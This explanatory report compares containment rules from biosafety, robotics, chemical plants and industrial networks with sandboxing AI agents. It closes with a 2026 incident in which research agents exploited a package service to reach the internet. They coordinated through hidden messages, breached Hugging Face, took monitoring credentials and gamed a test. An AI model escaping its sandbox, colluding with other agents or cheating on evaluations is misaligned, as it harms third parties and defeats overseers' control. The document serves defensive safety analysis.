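
### How much of this applies to AI agents

The robot and drone rules support giving substantial credit for controlled space when the boundary is physical or monitored by a sensor, crossing it triggers an automatic stop, and the operator can measure how long the stop takes. A sandbox for an AI agent can meet similar conditions if it blocks connections by default, monitors attempts to get out, and halts the agent automatically.

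The accident record also suggests that the openings needed for ordinary work deserve close scrutiny. Robot cells need doors for maintenance, and coding agents need access to software packages. The package service was the way out in the Hugging Face incident, and testers could miss such a route if they attack only the main barrier.

Factory fences mostly keep people away from a machine that usually can't leave its place. The deaths that Layne describes in detail happened to people who had come close to a machine, so they provide little evidence of how well a barrier would keep a machine inside.

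Drone containment is a closer match to AI containment because a drone can leave its controlled space. JARUS assumes that an escaping drone flies in a random direction for a random time, so it uses the average number of people in the surrounding area. That assumption is reasonable for a broken radio link or a faulty motor, but it would be wrong for an AI agent that probes its boundary, because the agent could try one route after another until one worked.

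Distance also protects people less from software than from robots. The fast robot needs 0.4 seconds to stop, and a gap of 1.22 m covers that delay. An agent with an open connection can reach a server on another continent in a fraction of a second, so no amount of distance makes up for a slow stop. Either the barrier has to block the action before it happens, or the agent must lack the permissions to do serious harm before it stops.

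## How biosafety matches laboratories to organisms

Distance does little to stop germs, because an infected worker can carry them home before anyone notices. A laboratory's barriers therefore have to contain the organism from the start. Biosafety specialists rate organisms and laboratories on separate four-level scales, then use a risk assessment to decide which level of laboratory the work needs.

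### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Risk groups describe the organism. The definitions used by NIH, the US medical research agency, depend on how serious the disease is and whether doctors can prevent or treat it:

- **Risk Group 1:** not associated with disease in healthy adults.
- **Risk Group 2:** causes disease that is rarely serious, and prevention or treatment is often available.
- **Risk Group 3:** causes serious or lethal disease, for which prevention or treatment may be available.
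- **Risk Group 4:** likely to cause serious or lethal disease, usually with no prevention or treatment.

Biosafety levels describe the laboratory. American laboratories take them from CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention first released in 1984 and now publishes with NIH. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from a professional association for biosafety, describes them as follows:

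| Level | Suitable for | Practices | Equipment and building |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Well-understood organisms that don't consistently make healthy adults ill | Hand-washing; no eating or drinking; care with needles; clean work surfaces | Gloves; adequate lighting |
| **2** | Organisms linked to human disease, with moderate risk | Limited access; an occupational health programme | A biosafety cabinet for work that may splash or create an aerosol |
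| **3** | Organisms that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Controlled access; all infectious work in a cabinet; live material leaves inside two containers | Gowns, and respirators where needed; two self-closing doors in a row; air that flows inwards |
| **4** | Dangerous organisms that spread through the air, are often fatal and have no vaccine or treatment | Change of clothes on entry; shower on exit; no waste leaves until staff have decontaminated it | Suits with their own air supply; airlocks; a sealed inner shell; separate ventilation |

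An aerosol is a cloud of droplets or particles small enough to stay in the air. A biosafety cabinet is a ventilated workbench that keeps aerosols away from the worker.

The stricter levels also require more evidence that the barriers work. Staff test a level 3 facility every year, and they inspect the essential containment and life-support systems of a level 4 laboratory every day. Level 4 also covers relatives of the most dangerous organisms when nobody knows how easily those relatives spread, so uncertainty is a reason for strict containment.

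### One bacterium at several levels

CDC's manual makes "protocol-driven risk assessment" its core principle, so the choice of laboratory depends on the planned procedure as well as the organism. A Group 3 organism therefore does not always belong in a level 3 laboratory, despite the matching numbers. According to training slides from New York State's Wadsworth Center, staff first find the organism's risk group, identify the hazards of the procedure and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They then choose a biosafety level and any extra protections, check that the staff are proficient and the equipment is sound, and review the plan with knowledgeable colleagues.

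Tuberculosis shows how much the procedure matters. The bacteria are in Risk Group 3, and fewer than ten can be enough to infect someone. Yet CDC/NIH's *Agent Summary Statements*, the part of the manual that covers individual organisms, recommends different containment for different kinds of tuberculosis work:

| Work | Recommended containment |
|---|---|
| **Handling patient samples without creating an aerosol** | Level 2 |
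| **Growing and handling cultures** | Level 3 |
| **Studying infected rodents** | Animal level 2, with level 3 practices |
| **Infecting rodents through the air** | Animal level 3 |
| **Handling small amounts of the weakened vaccine strain** | Level 2, if the laboratory doesn't culture tuberculosis and has no level 3 rooms |

Growing a culture multiplies the bacteria, and the main hazard for laboratory staff is breathing in an aerosol. A patient's sample can therefore stay at level 2 as long as nobody handles it in a way that puts bacteria into the air. Infected mice and guinea pigs don't cough out infectious droplets, but their soiled litter can still release bacteria, which is partly why their keepers follow level 3 practices in a level 2 building.

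The recommended level can also rise during the work. A hospital laboratory may start a culture from a patient's sample at level 2 without knowing what is in it. As soon as staff suspect anthrax, CDC and NIH recommend level 3 practices for any further work. A wrong identification can therefore leave people with too little protection. Many laboratory cases of brucellosis, a disease that people usually catch from animals, appear to come from mishandling or misidentifying the bacteria. In one episode, laboratories mishandled a sample sent out to test their skills, which exposed 916 workers to a vaccine strain that can make people ill.

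Sometimes one piece of equipment matters more than the level of the room. *Agent Summary Statements* allows cultures of the bacterium that causes meningococcal disease at level 2, but recommends doing all the work in a biosafety cabinet. Almost all the microbiologists known to have caught the disease at work had handled the bacteria on an open bench. Half of the infected microbiologists died, compared with 12–15% of patients in the general population.

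CDC and NIH call these recommendations a starting point for a laboratory's own assessment. They can't fully account for the size of a sample, the concentration of the organism, or changes in its virulence or drug resistance.

### Why WHO dropped the fixed match

The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* (2020) no longer links each risk group to a biosafety level. Every laboratory has to meet core requirements, which cover working practices, training, building design, protective equipment, waste and emergencies. If a local risk assessment finds that these aren't enough, the laboratory adds "heightened control measures". The most dangerous work needs "maximum containment measures".

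A laboratory can choose heightened measures one at a time, so it might add a cabinet and respirators without rebuilding its rooms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories could sequence the virus from patients' samples under the core requirements, plus any heightened measures they assessed as necessary, but growing the live virus needed stricter containment.

WHO uses COVID-19 to show why containment shouldn't depend on the organism alone. Health workers did rapid tests outside laboratories, while scientists isolated the virus under much tighter controls. A rule based only on the virus would have treated both the same way. WHO argues that flexible rules make better use of limited resources, which matters most in countries that can't afford many high-containment rooms. Needlessly strict safeguards can also reduce safety if staff start bypassing them.

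But a local assessment depends on the skill and honesty of the people making it. Two laboratories might assess the same work differently, and a laboratory has an incentive to find a low risk if doing so saves it money. An inspector can check for two doors and inward airflow more easily than for good judgement. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a review of certification systems, argues for global standardisation.

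The US manual's editors faced a similar choice when they asked, at a meeting recorded in the National Academies' *Workshop Discussion*, whether users wanted more prescriptive rules. Tom Ksiazek of the University of Texas Medical Branch explained that the pressure for stricter rules came from the regulation of "select agents", which are organisms and toxins that the US lists as dangerous and that many laboratories never handle. The manual's sixth edition remained advisory, although CDC recognises that some people use it as a regulation.

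The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Biosafety Directive for Mycobacterium tuberculosis Complex (MTBC)* accepts that some work with Group 3 organisms can go ahead at a lower containment level, including diagnostic work that is less likely to create aerosols. But only the government can set the reduced requirements, through a licence, a permit or a directive like this one.

This is a useful model for containment credits. With a published default and reductions that someone else must approve, a company could contribute its knowledge of its own sandbox without setting its own credit.

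### What the accident record can show

A 2024 review by Blacksell and colleagues in *The Lancet Microbe* collected reports of laboratory-acquired infections and escapes from 2000 to 2021. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, the review found 309 cases, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens. Procedural errors by staff were associated with 69.3% of cases. About three-quarters of the escapes involved Risk Group 3 organisms, most of the rest Group 2, and fewer than 7% Group 4.

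Level 4 laboratories might have had more escapes per laboratory than level 3 laboratories, despite having fewer in total. Group 3 organisms escaped about 11 times as often as Group 4 organisms, but there were probably more than 50 times as many level 3 laboratories. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports 38 level 4 laboratories worldwide in 2010 and 2011, and several thousand at level 3.

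That comparison is very rough. The Group 4 share probably rests on only a few cases, an organism can escape from a laboratory below its usual level, and an escape of a very dangerous organism is more likely to make the news. Still, it means the review doesn't show how much safety each level adds. Measuring that would require counting the hours of work done at each level, as well as the accidents.

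Strict containment has sometimes failed. In the early 2000s, laboratory escapes of the SARS virus led to six documented cases. One came from a level 3 laboratory in Singapore, four from a single level 3 laboratory in China, and one from a level 4 laboratory in Taiwan.

Many accidents never appear in a published list. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes all earlier lists as incomplete, partly because they rely on laboratories to report their own mistakes. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* notes that even when an infection is discovered, investigators often can't find the cause. The high share of procedural errors may therefore partly reflect which accidents people could explain.

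Reports of smaller incidents can reveal a torn glove or a faulty door before it causes an infection. US laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Only 11 involved an infection, none of them fatal, and nobody passed the infection on. A list of infections alone would have left out the other 98% of reports. AI companies could learn in the same way from attempts to cross a sandbox boundary, even if they all fail.

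Experience doesn't seem to prevent accidents. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people infected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. Experienced staff may do more of the hands-on work, so this doesn't show that experience makes people careless. Six of the nine incidents involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*, which laboratories usually handle at biosafety level 2.

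### The drains at Pirbright

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out among livestock in Surrey, in southern England. The virus was a laboratory strain that three organisations at the Pirbright research site worked with. It probably escaped through a leaking drain shared by two of them, the Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine manufacturer Merial.

A pathogen's hazard rating depends on which species the scale covers. Foot-and-mouth was in category 4 of the British rules for animal pathogens, according to Process Engineering's *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings*, but it would rank low on NIH's scale, which covers only human disease.

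Inspectors found no defects in the major safety features of the high-containment laboratories, including their air filters. But the Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) judged it likely that waste water carrying live virus had entered the site's drains. The agency's chief executive, quoted in The Irish Times' *Drains blamed for UK foot-and-mouth*, described unsealed manholes and long-term damage to the pipes, some of it from tree roots. Nobody was properly controlling building work and the movement of soil nearby.

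The virus probably leaked into the ground in late July. Floodwater then seems to have spread contaminated soil onto the tyres of vehicles, which carried it off the site.

The division of responsibility made the weakness easier to miss. Merial was responsible for treating its waste before sending it to the institute for final treatment, and Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) reports that it did so. That first treatment did not reliably kill all the virus, so safety depended on the pipe between the two treatments, which an inspection of either laboratory's rooms could have missed.

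A biosafety level describes the containment a laboratory should have, but Pirbright shows that the actual containment can deteriorate while the assigned level stays the same. Shared services and old settings can weaken AI sandboxes in a similar way. For example, a faulty DNS setting let one of OpenAI's research agents reach an outside chatbot.

### Work barred at any level

For most organisms, better containment allows more dangerous work, but US policy now makes an exception. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous.

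The policy prohibits work that aims to produce any of seven outcomes, produces one, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the work could also seriously harm society. The outcomes are making an agent more harmful; helping it defeat immunity or vaccines; helping it resist treatment or escape detection; helping it survive or spread; changing which hosts or tissues it infects; making a host population more susceptible; and recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

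Using a level 4 laboratory doesn't exempt a project. If a project might produce one of the seven outcomes, an independent body reviews it before an agency can fund it. The researchers must submit a risk mitigation plan that ensures the prohibited work won't happen. The policy states that this is "not a plan on how to allow" such work. If a funded project unexpectedly moves into prohibited territory, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

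Even very good containment might not be enough if an organism could kill many people. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of releasing an organism that would kill a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Making a release ten times less likely would still leave an expected 10 deaths a year. At the original 1 in 10,000 chance, an organism that would kill only ten people would have an expected toll of one death in a thousand years.

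The health department's summary of the policy, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), describes the prohibited work as having no benefits commensurate with its risks. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) disagree, and warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy partly addresses this concern by having officials weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harms.

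The prohibition covers only federal funding, so it doesn't stop a laboratory that receives none. In *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties, although the rules for select agents are a partial exception. The policy also doesn't cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern". Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their detailed guidance.

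OpenAI's rule for models with Critical capability is in principle less strict than the US policy, because it allows the work once safeguards are adequate. An AI rule modelled on the US policy would name kinds of training or experiment that are prohibited however secure the sandbox is.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after biosafety levels, but the original version tied them to capability more tightly than biosafety ties laboratories to organisms. Like the fixed match that WHO abandoned, this left little room for differences between procedures. The tuberculosis recommendations suggest that containment could also depend on the task. A model could summarise bug reports in an ordinary sandbox but would need a stronger one to write attacks based on those reports. OpenAI already does something similar by applying its strictest isolation to all cyber-related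 research, whichever model is involved.

Organisms are also easier to classify than AI models because they change more slowly. Tuberculosis bacteria in a freezer will be much the same next year, so a committee's advice about them can stay useful for a long time. The fifth edition of the US biosafety manual came out in 2009 and the sixth in 2020. A model can gain abilities within weeks through further training, better tools or a new harness, so a rating based on last month's tests may already be too low.

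Organisms can change too, since they can acquire drug resistance and researchers can alter them on purpose. The US policy therefore requires researchers to keep reassessing their work and to stop if the hazard grows. AI developers could adopt that rule more easily than the four levels. They would test a model during training and stop if its abilities exceeded what the sandbox could safely contain.

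Pathogens also don't plan their escapes. The virus at Pirbright leaked from a cracked pipe by accident, and it needed a flood and passing vehicles to spread further. Laboratory accident rates are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often an AI agent that probes its boundary would escape.

The difference also affects testing. A laboratory can measure how many particles get through an air filter, and the result should hold until the filter wears out or is damaged. But a stronger model can make a sandbox's test results obsolete even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

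## How industry zones hazardous plants and credits protective barriers

The accident record doesn't show how much safety each biosafety level adds. Engineers at refineries and chemical plants try to put a number on how much safety each of their own barriers adds. They also divide the land in and around a plant into zones, because the same leak may do no harm in one place and kill people in another.

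### Zones for explosive gas

A gas explosion needs flammable gas, air and something to ignite them at the same time. An ordinary light switch makes a spark that is harmless in an office but could ignite a leak at a fuel depot. British employers therefore have to classify places where an explosive atmosphere may occur. *Hazardous Area Classification and Control of Ignition Sources*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the same three gas zones as the international standard IEC 60079-10-1.

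| Zone | When explosive gas is present | Common figure, hours a year | Equipment category |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Continuously or for long periods | More than 1,000 | 1 |
| **1** | Likely in normal operation | 10 to 1,000 | 2 |
| **2** | Unlikely in normal operation, and only briefly | Less than 10 | 3 |

No official body has adopted the hours in the table, but HSE considers them the best values for anyone who wants numbers.

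Category 1 equipment meets the strictest requirements. It may be "intrinsically safe", meaning its circuits carry too little energy to ignite the gas even if something goes wrong. In Zone 1, a manufacturer can instead put sparking parts in a flameproof enclosure that contains any explosion.

Some invented figures show why the zones matter. Suppose that once every ten years, a motor develops a fault that could ignite gas. If gas surrounds the motor for 5,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, the fault will cause an explosion about once in 18 years. If gas is there for only one hour a year, it will cause one about once in 88,000 years. A motor exposed to gas for 5,000 hours a year would therefore have to be 5,000 times more reliable to be equally safe.

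Robots and drones get lighter requirements in better environments. Gas zoning applies the same logic by requiring safer devices in worse environments. Hostile text is a fair equivalent of the gas for an AI agent, so an agent that reads the open web needs to resist planted instructions more reliably than one that reads only trusted files.

The choice of equipment also depends on which gas might leak. The surface of equipment in temperature class T1 may reach 450°C, while the limit for class T6, used for gases that ignite at low temperatures, is 85°C. If several materials could be present, the equipment must meet the strictest classification that any of them requires.

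However, the zones cover only how often gas is present, not how many people an explosion would hurt. They also leave out catastrophic failures such as a burst vessel, which engineers have to study separately. If the consequences are especially serious, HSE prefers better equipment to a larger or stricter zone. In one HSE example, a proposal put an entire aircraft hangar in Zone 1, although staff would rarely use fuel warm enough to give off explosive vapour. The floor needed regular sweeping, but it was hard to find a floor cleaner certified for Zone 1. HSE advised against a standing exception for an ordinary machine and recommended a more realistic zone, with special instructions for the rare days when staff used more volatile fuel.

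Because certified lift trucks are expensive, HSE expects many employers to look for reasons not to zone their storage yards at all. Its inspectors check whether anyone has moved a zone boundary to avoid the rules. They also ask whether employers reconsider the zones when they modify a plant, because a new wall can block the breeze that carried vapour away.

### Planning zones around a plant

HSE uses another set of zones to limit how many people live and work near a plant that could have a major accident. Local planning authorities must consult HSE before they allow certain developments nearby, such as housing. HSE first calculates the yearly chance that a typical resident at each spot would receive a "dangerous dose" or worse. A dangerous dose causes severe distress to everyone exposed, puts some of them in hospital and kills about 1%.

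The inner zone extends to the line where this chance is 10 in a million a year. The middle zone extends to 1 in a million, and the outer zone to 0.3 in a million. HSE then gives the proposed development a sensitivity level, based on how many people would be there, how vulnerable they are and how easily they could get away. The zone and the level together determine whether HSE advises against the development:

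| Sensitivity level | Example | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Factory | Not against | Not against | Not against |
| **2** | Houses | Against | Not against | Not against |
| **3** | Primary school | Against | Against | Not against |
| **4** | Large hospital or football ground | Against | Against | Against |

Suppose developers want to build a school and a warehouse side by side, where the risk is 2 in a million a year, which puts both in the middle zone. The warehouse has two storeys and 30 workers, so it is at level 1 and HSE doesn't advise against it. The school has a one-hectare site and is at level 3, so HSE does advise against it. HSE treats them differently because it expects the warehouse workers to be fit and easy to organise in an emergency, while children are more vulnerable and harder to evacuate.

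If both projects moved to the outer zone, HSE would accept the school too. But a school with a site larger than 1.4 hectares would be at level 4, and HSE would advise against it in any zone. The warehouse would rise to level 2 if there were 100 or more people in the building, and HSE would then advise against it in the inner zone.

Several of HSE's working rules would suit AI agents. HSE calculates risk from the largest quantity of each substance that the site has consent to store, even if the tanks are half empty, because the operator could fill them at any time. Similarly, an assessor could rate an agent's environment by every permission the agent holds, including those it has never used. HSE also makes no allowance for temporary buildings. If a development crosses a zone boundary, HSE normally places all of it in the zone closer to the hazard.

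The rules are weaker against gradual growth. HSE may relax its advice for an extension that adds no more than 10% to the number of people at an existing development. Eight successive extensions of that size would more than double the number. HSE's software can't account for earlier extensions, so HSE relies on planning authorities to notice them. National guidance warns authorities about developers who split a large project into several small applications. HSE can only advise, and an authority that has considered its advice may still approve the development.

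### The trailers at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid ran through relief valves into a drum whose stack was open to the air. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes a "geyser-like release" from the stack. An idling vehicle probably ignited the vapour.

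All 15 people died in or near trailers used as temporary offices. The closest trailer was 121 feet (37 metres) from the drum, according to the CSB. Most of the trailers were there for contractors overhauling a different unit across the road, and BP had chosen the spot mainly for convenience.

The refinery had an assessment of where buildings could safely stand. Staff renewed it in 2002 and planned to renew it again in 2007. In between, they were supposed to review every new building, including trailers, under a procedure for managing changes. The CSB's 2007 final report shows how the site departed from its assessment.

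In 2002, the refinery installed water, power or other services for trailers on the empty ground beside the unit, and never removed them. In September 2004, a team reviewed a plan to put one large trailer there. They had to answer on a checklist whether the trailer would be within 350 feet of a processing unit. They correctly answered yes, which required them to do a fuller analysis. Nobody on the team had training in the method, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Contractors moved in that November, although the unit's superintendent never approved the change. In January and February 2005, the refinery added nine more trailers without any review.

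The method also made trailers look safer than they were, because the industry guideline behind it normally averaged a building's occupancy over a year. If 20 people each spend 40 hours a week in a trailer for eight weeks, its occupancy is 800 person-hours a week during that period but averages only 123 over the year. That average is below the threshold for further study, which companies could set between 200 and 400 person-hours a week. A separate test of peak occupancy might catch the trailer, but companies could set that limit anywhere from five to 40 people.

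In September 2004, someone at another BP refinery raised the problem with short-term trailers in an email. The Texas City refinery dismissed the concern on the grounds that its checklist called for a distance of 350 feet. But the checklist allowed trailers closer than that and only required an analysis for them.

The refinery also required managers to confirm before a start-up that everyone who wasn't needed had left the unit and neighbouring units. They carried out none of the steps in this procedure before the March start-up, so the trailers were occupied when an accident was most likely.

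The American Petroleum Institute later wrote a standard that bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas. BP created zones where occupied trailers are not allowed, even if that meant putting the trailers outside the refinery. The CSB also asked the US workplace safety regulator to require reviews of organisational changes that could affect safety, such as budget and staff cuts. In March 2025, the CSB was still waiting for an acceptable response.

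An AI agent's rating can go out of date in the same way if a company adds connections to the agent's sandbox one at a time and nobody repeats the assessment.

### How a barrier earns credit

Texas City also had instruments to stop the tower from overfilling. A safety review had cited the level gauge and its alarm as reasons to think overfilling wasn't a credible danger. But on the day of the explosion, the gauge showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the tower contained 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to use. CSB attributed the instrument failures largely to poor maintenance and testing, so one weakness undermined several protections.

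Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method for deciding how much to rely on protections like these. The refinery didn't plan to use it on this unit until 2008. In *LOPA*, King (2015) explains that a team first defines the accident and lists everything that could start it. The team then lists the independent layers that could each stop the accident, and any other conditions the accident requires, such as a source of ignition. Finally, it multiplies the frequency of each cause by the probability that every layer fails and every condition is met.

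In one of King's examples, a fault occurs 0.1 times a year. The three protective layers fail with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, and the remaining condition has a probability of 0.5:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years

The layers reduce the frequency by factors of 10, 5 and 20, for a combined credit of 1,000. King adds two other causes, which occur 0.2 and 0.6 times a year, and the same layers apply to both. The total is 0.00045 accidents a year, or about one in 2,200 years. A team that overlooked the most common cause would underestimate the risk by a factor of three.

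A company can also use the method to work out how reliable a new layer must be. Without the last layer, King's three causes would lead to 0.009 accidents a year. If the company accepts no more than 0.0001, the last layer may fail at most once in every 90 times it is needed.

These numbers mean something only if each layer deserves its credit. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), British guidance that followed an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, sets three conditions:

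- **Effective:** the layer can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from another layer.
- **Independent:** it doesn't depend on another layer, or on the thing whose failure started the trouble.
- **Auditable:** people can keep checking that it works, usually with realistic tests.

How well a barrier works depends on the type of accident. A wall around a petrol tank can keep spilled petrol out of a river, but it doesn't stop a cloud of vapour from forming.

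King describes a team that gave a high-temperature alarm a failure probability of 0.1. The operators' manual told them to check some valves and the flow of gas, but not to stop the heating. It listed the consequence of ignoring the alarm as small and commercial, although the accident could kill up to 16 people. The operators would also have had only a few minutes to act. King thought a failure probability of 1.0 would be more reasonable, which means giving the alarm no credit. A permission request that users approve almost automatically also deserves little credit as a barrier.

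The Process Safety Leadership Group also caps the credit for some layers. An operator's response to an alarm from the ordinary control system can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, as can an automatic shutdown that doesn't meet BS EN 61511, the standard for safety systems. Unless the control system itself meets that standard, a company can't claim that the system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. This limit applies even if the site has recorded a lower failure rate, partly because staff may modify an ordinary control system without the careful checks used for safety systems.

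King would also scrutinise the credit a team takes for favourable conditions. In one assessment, these reduced the estimated risk by a factor of more than 7,000, mostly because the team assumed that the plant was vulnerable only 0.27% of the time. He suggests limiting the combined reduction from all such conditions to a factor of about 100, or at least examining larger reductions more closely.

Another common mistake is to assume that people are equally likely to be present whatever starts the accident. In one of King's cases, a team put the chance that staff were in the building at 0.27, based on normal working hours. But one cause was a valve left open after maintenance, which would become apparent at start-up, when staff have to be there. For that cause, the right figure was probably 1.0.

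### One fault behind several layers

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. The table below repeats King's calculation, varying how much the layers share.

| What the layers share | Calculation | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 | Once in 20,000 years |
| **Two layers use one sensor, so they count as a single layer** | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 | Once in 4,000 years |
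| **All three use the gauge whose failure started the trouble** | 0.1 × 0.5 | Once in 20 years |

In the last row, the plant has the same three layers on paper but gets no credit for them. King found a milder case of this in a real assessment of a chemical reactor. The team had counted two emergency cooling systems as separate layers. The systems had separate water supplies but relied on the same temperature sensors, so King counted them as one layer.

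Buncefield had both a shared fault and an unreliable backup. On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 was filling with petrol. The Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield* explains that staff had a gauge to monitor the level, and that an independent switch was meant to stop the filling if it got too high. The gauge stuck, as it had repeatedly since August, and the switch didn't work, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011).

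The depot also had level alarms, but they took their signal from the gauge, so the stuck gauge disabled them too, according to an analysis by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The switch didn't depend on the gauge, but it was in the wrong position, and people at the site didn't properly understand how it worked. Staff knew the gauge was unreliable and had been using alarm clocks to time the filling. About 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed before the vapour ignited, and the damage came to more than $1.6 billion.

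The staff, the alarms and the switch seemed to give Buncefield three ways to prevent an overflow. But the staff and the alarms both relied on the gauge, so its failure disabled both, and a realistic test should have shown that the switch didn't work. An AI sandbox could also lose two protections at once if its network filter and its monitoring run on one server, or if one administrator's password can turn off both.

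### Security levels for industrial networks

A hacker, unlike a stuck gauge, searches for the weakest part of a plant. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, therefore defines protection in terms of the attacker. Engineers first divide the network into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs. The connections between zones are called conduits. At a refinery, the office computers, the control system and the emergency shutdown system might each have their own zone. A conduit could let the control system send production figures to the office but allow no commands back.

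The engineers then choose a target security level for each zone and conduit:

| Security level | Protects against |
|---|---|
| **1** | Accidental or casual misuse |
| **2** | Deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| **3** | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means, with moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation |
| **4** | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means, with extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation |

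The standards distinguish this target from the level a product can provide and the level the installed system achieves. A firewall capable of level 3 might provide much less if someone leaves its default password in place.

The levels don't come with failure probabilities, for a good reason. An attacker skilled enough to get through one barrier is more likely than most to get through the next, so the attacker's skill is a shared cause of failure. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert who gets through any barrier 90% of the time, and the others never get through. Each barrier then lets through 9% of all attackers when tested alone. Three barriers together let through 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about one attacker in 14. Multiplying the separate test results gives 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about one in 1,400, which overstates the protection by a factor of 100, even if the barriers have no parts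 in common.

With AI agents, the attacker may be the agent itself or an outsider who plants instructions. Level 1 might be enough for a sandbox around a weak model that occasionally runs a wrong command. A model that can find new flaws in well-defended software calls for something closer to level 3 or 4. The earlier escape calculation gave containment less credit against the stronger model for the same reason. The levels are harder to apply to a model's motivation, which is harder to test than its skill.

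### Credit for a coding agent's sandbox

The shop with the coding agent could use the same rules to check its own claims. Suppose its agent tries to send something out of the sandbox ten times a year. The shop believes that the virtual machine fails once in 100 attempts, the network filter once in 100 and the monitoring once in ten. Multiplying these figures gives a credit of 100,000, which implies one escape in 10,000 years.

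An assessor finds that the filter runs on the same computer as the virtual machine, so an agent that takes over the computer can turn off the filter. The two therefore count as one layer. The monitoring gets no credit because it sends an email that staff read the next morning, and an upload takes seconds. The shop has never tested the remaining layer against attacks as good as the model could make. If the assessor borrows the cap of 10 from process safety, the credit falls from 100,000 to 10, and the estimate rises to one escape a year.

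The shop could regain some of the credit by moving the filter to a separate computer with its own password, having the monitoring system block uploads automatically, and having a model at least as strong as its agent attack the whole setup. It would need to repeat the attack whenever it changed the model or added a connection.

The cap of ten is a convention for equipment whose faults engineers have studied for decades, and it may be too high for a barrier that a capable model is trying to defeat.

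## Does containment hold when the agent is capable?

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations from inside environments that testers had set up to study them safely. In some cases, the agents broke through the boundary, which is evidence that it was too weak for the model. In others, there was no boundary because someone had connected the environment to the internet by mistake, or the testers had left it open on purpose. These cases are not evidence of how strong barriers are, but the accidental connections show that operators can be wrong about what they have built.

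### The boundary that agents broke

OpenAI runs many of its tests in sandboxes in the cloud. The sandboxes for its cybersecurity tests had no internet access, and OpenAI hadn't enabled communication between agents on separate tasks. The agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated these sandboxes.

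Agents used previously unknown flaws in the package service to reach the internet. They also left messages for one another there. This began in May, while OpenAI was training research models it never planned to release. By July, agents that should have been working separately were sharing discoveries and dividing up the work.

From 10 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to their test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Some were credentials from the company's security monitoring tool, and monitoring is a doubtful second barrier if agents can obtain the credentials it depends on.

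OpenAI could have discovered what the agents were doing much earlier. One team saw an agent using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a breakdown of the package service in early July didn't understand what the agents had been doing. Staff rebuilt the service, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. A security alert on 19 July led to a full investigation, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion. OpenAI has software that monitors the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

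The test seems to have made attacks on the boundary more likely. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking because they had read that the test also checked the method. OpenAI's version didn't check the method, so the extra attacks didn't help their scores.

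One agent's discovery helped many others, which the earlier escape calculation did not account for. A low failure rate per attempt, measured on agents working alone, would have made containment seem safer than it was.

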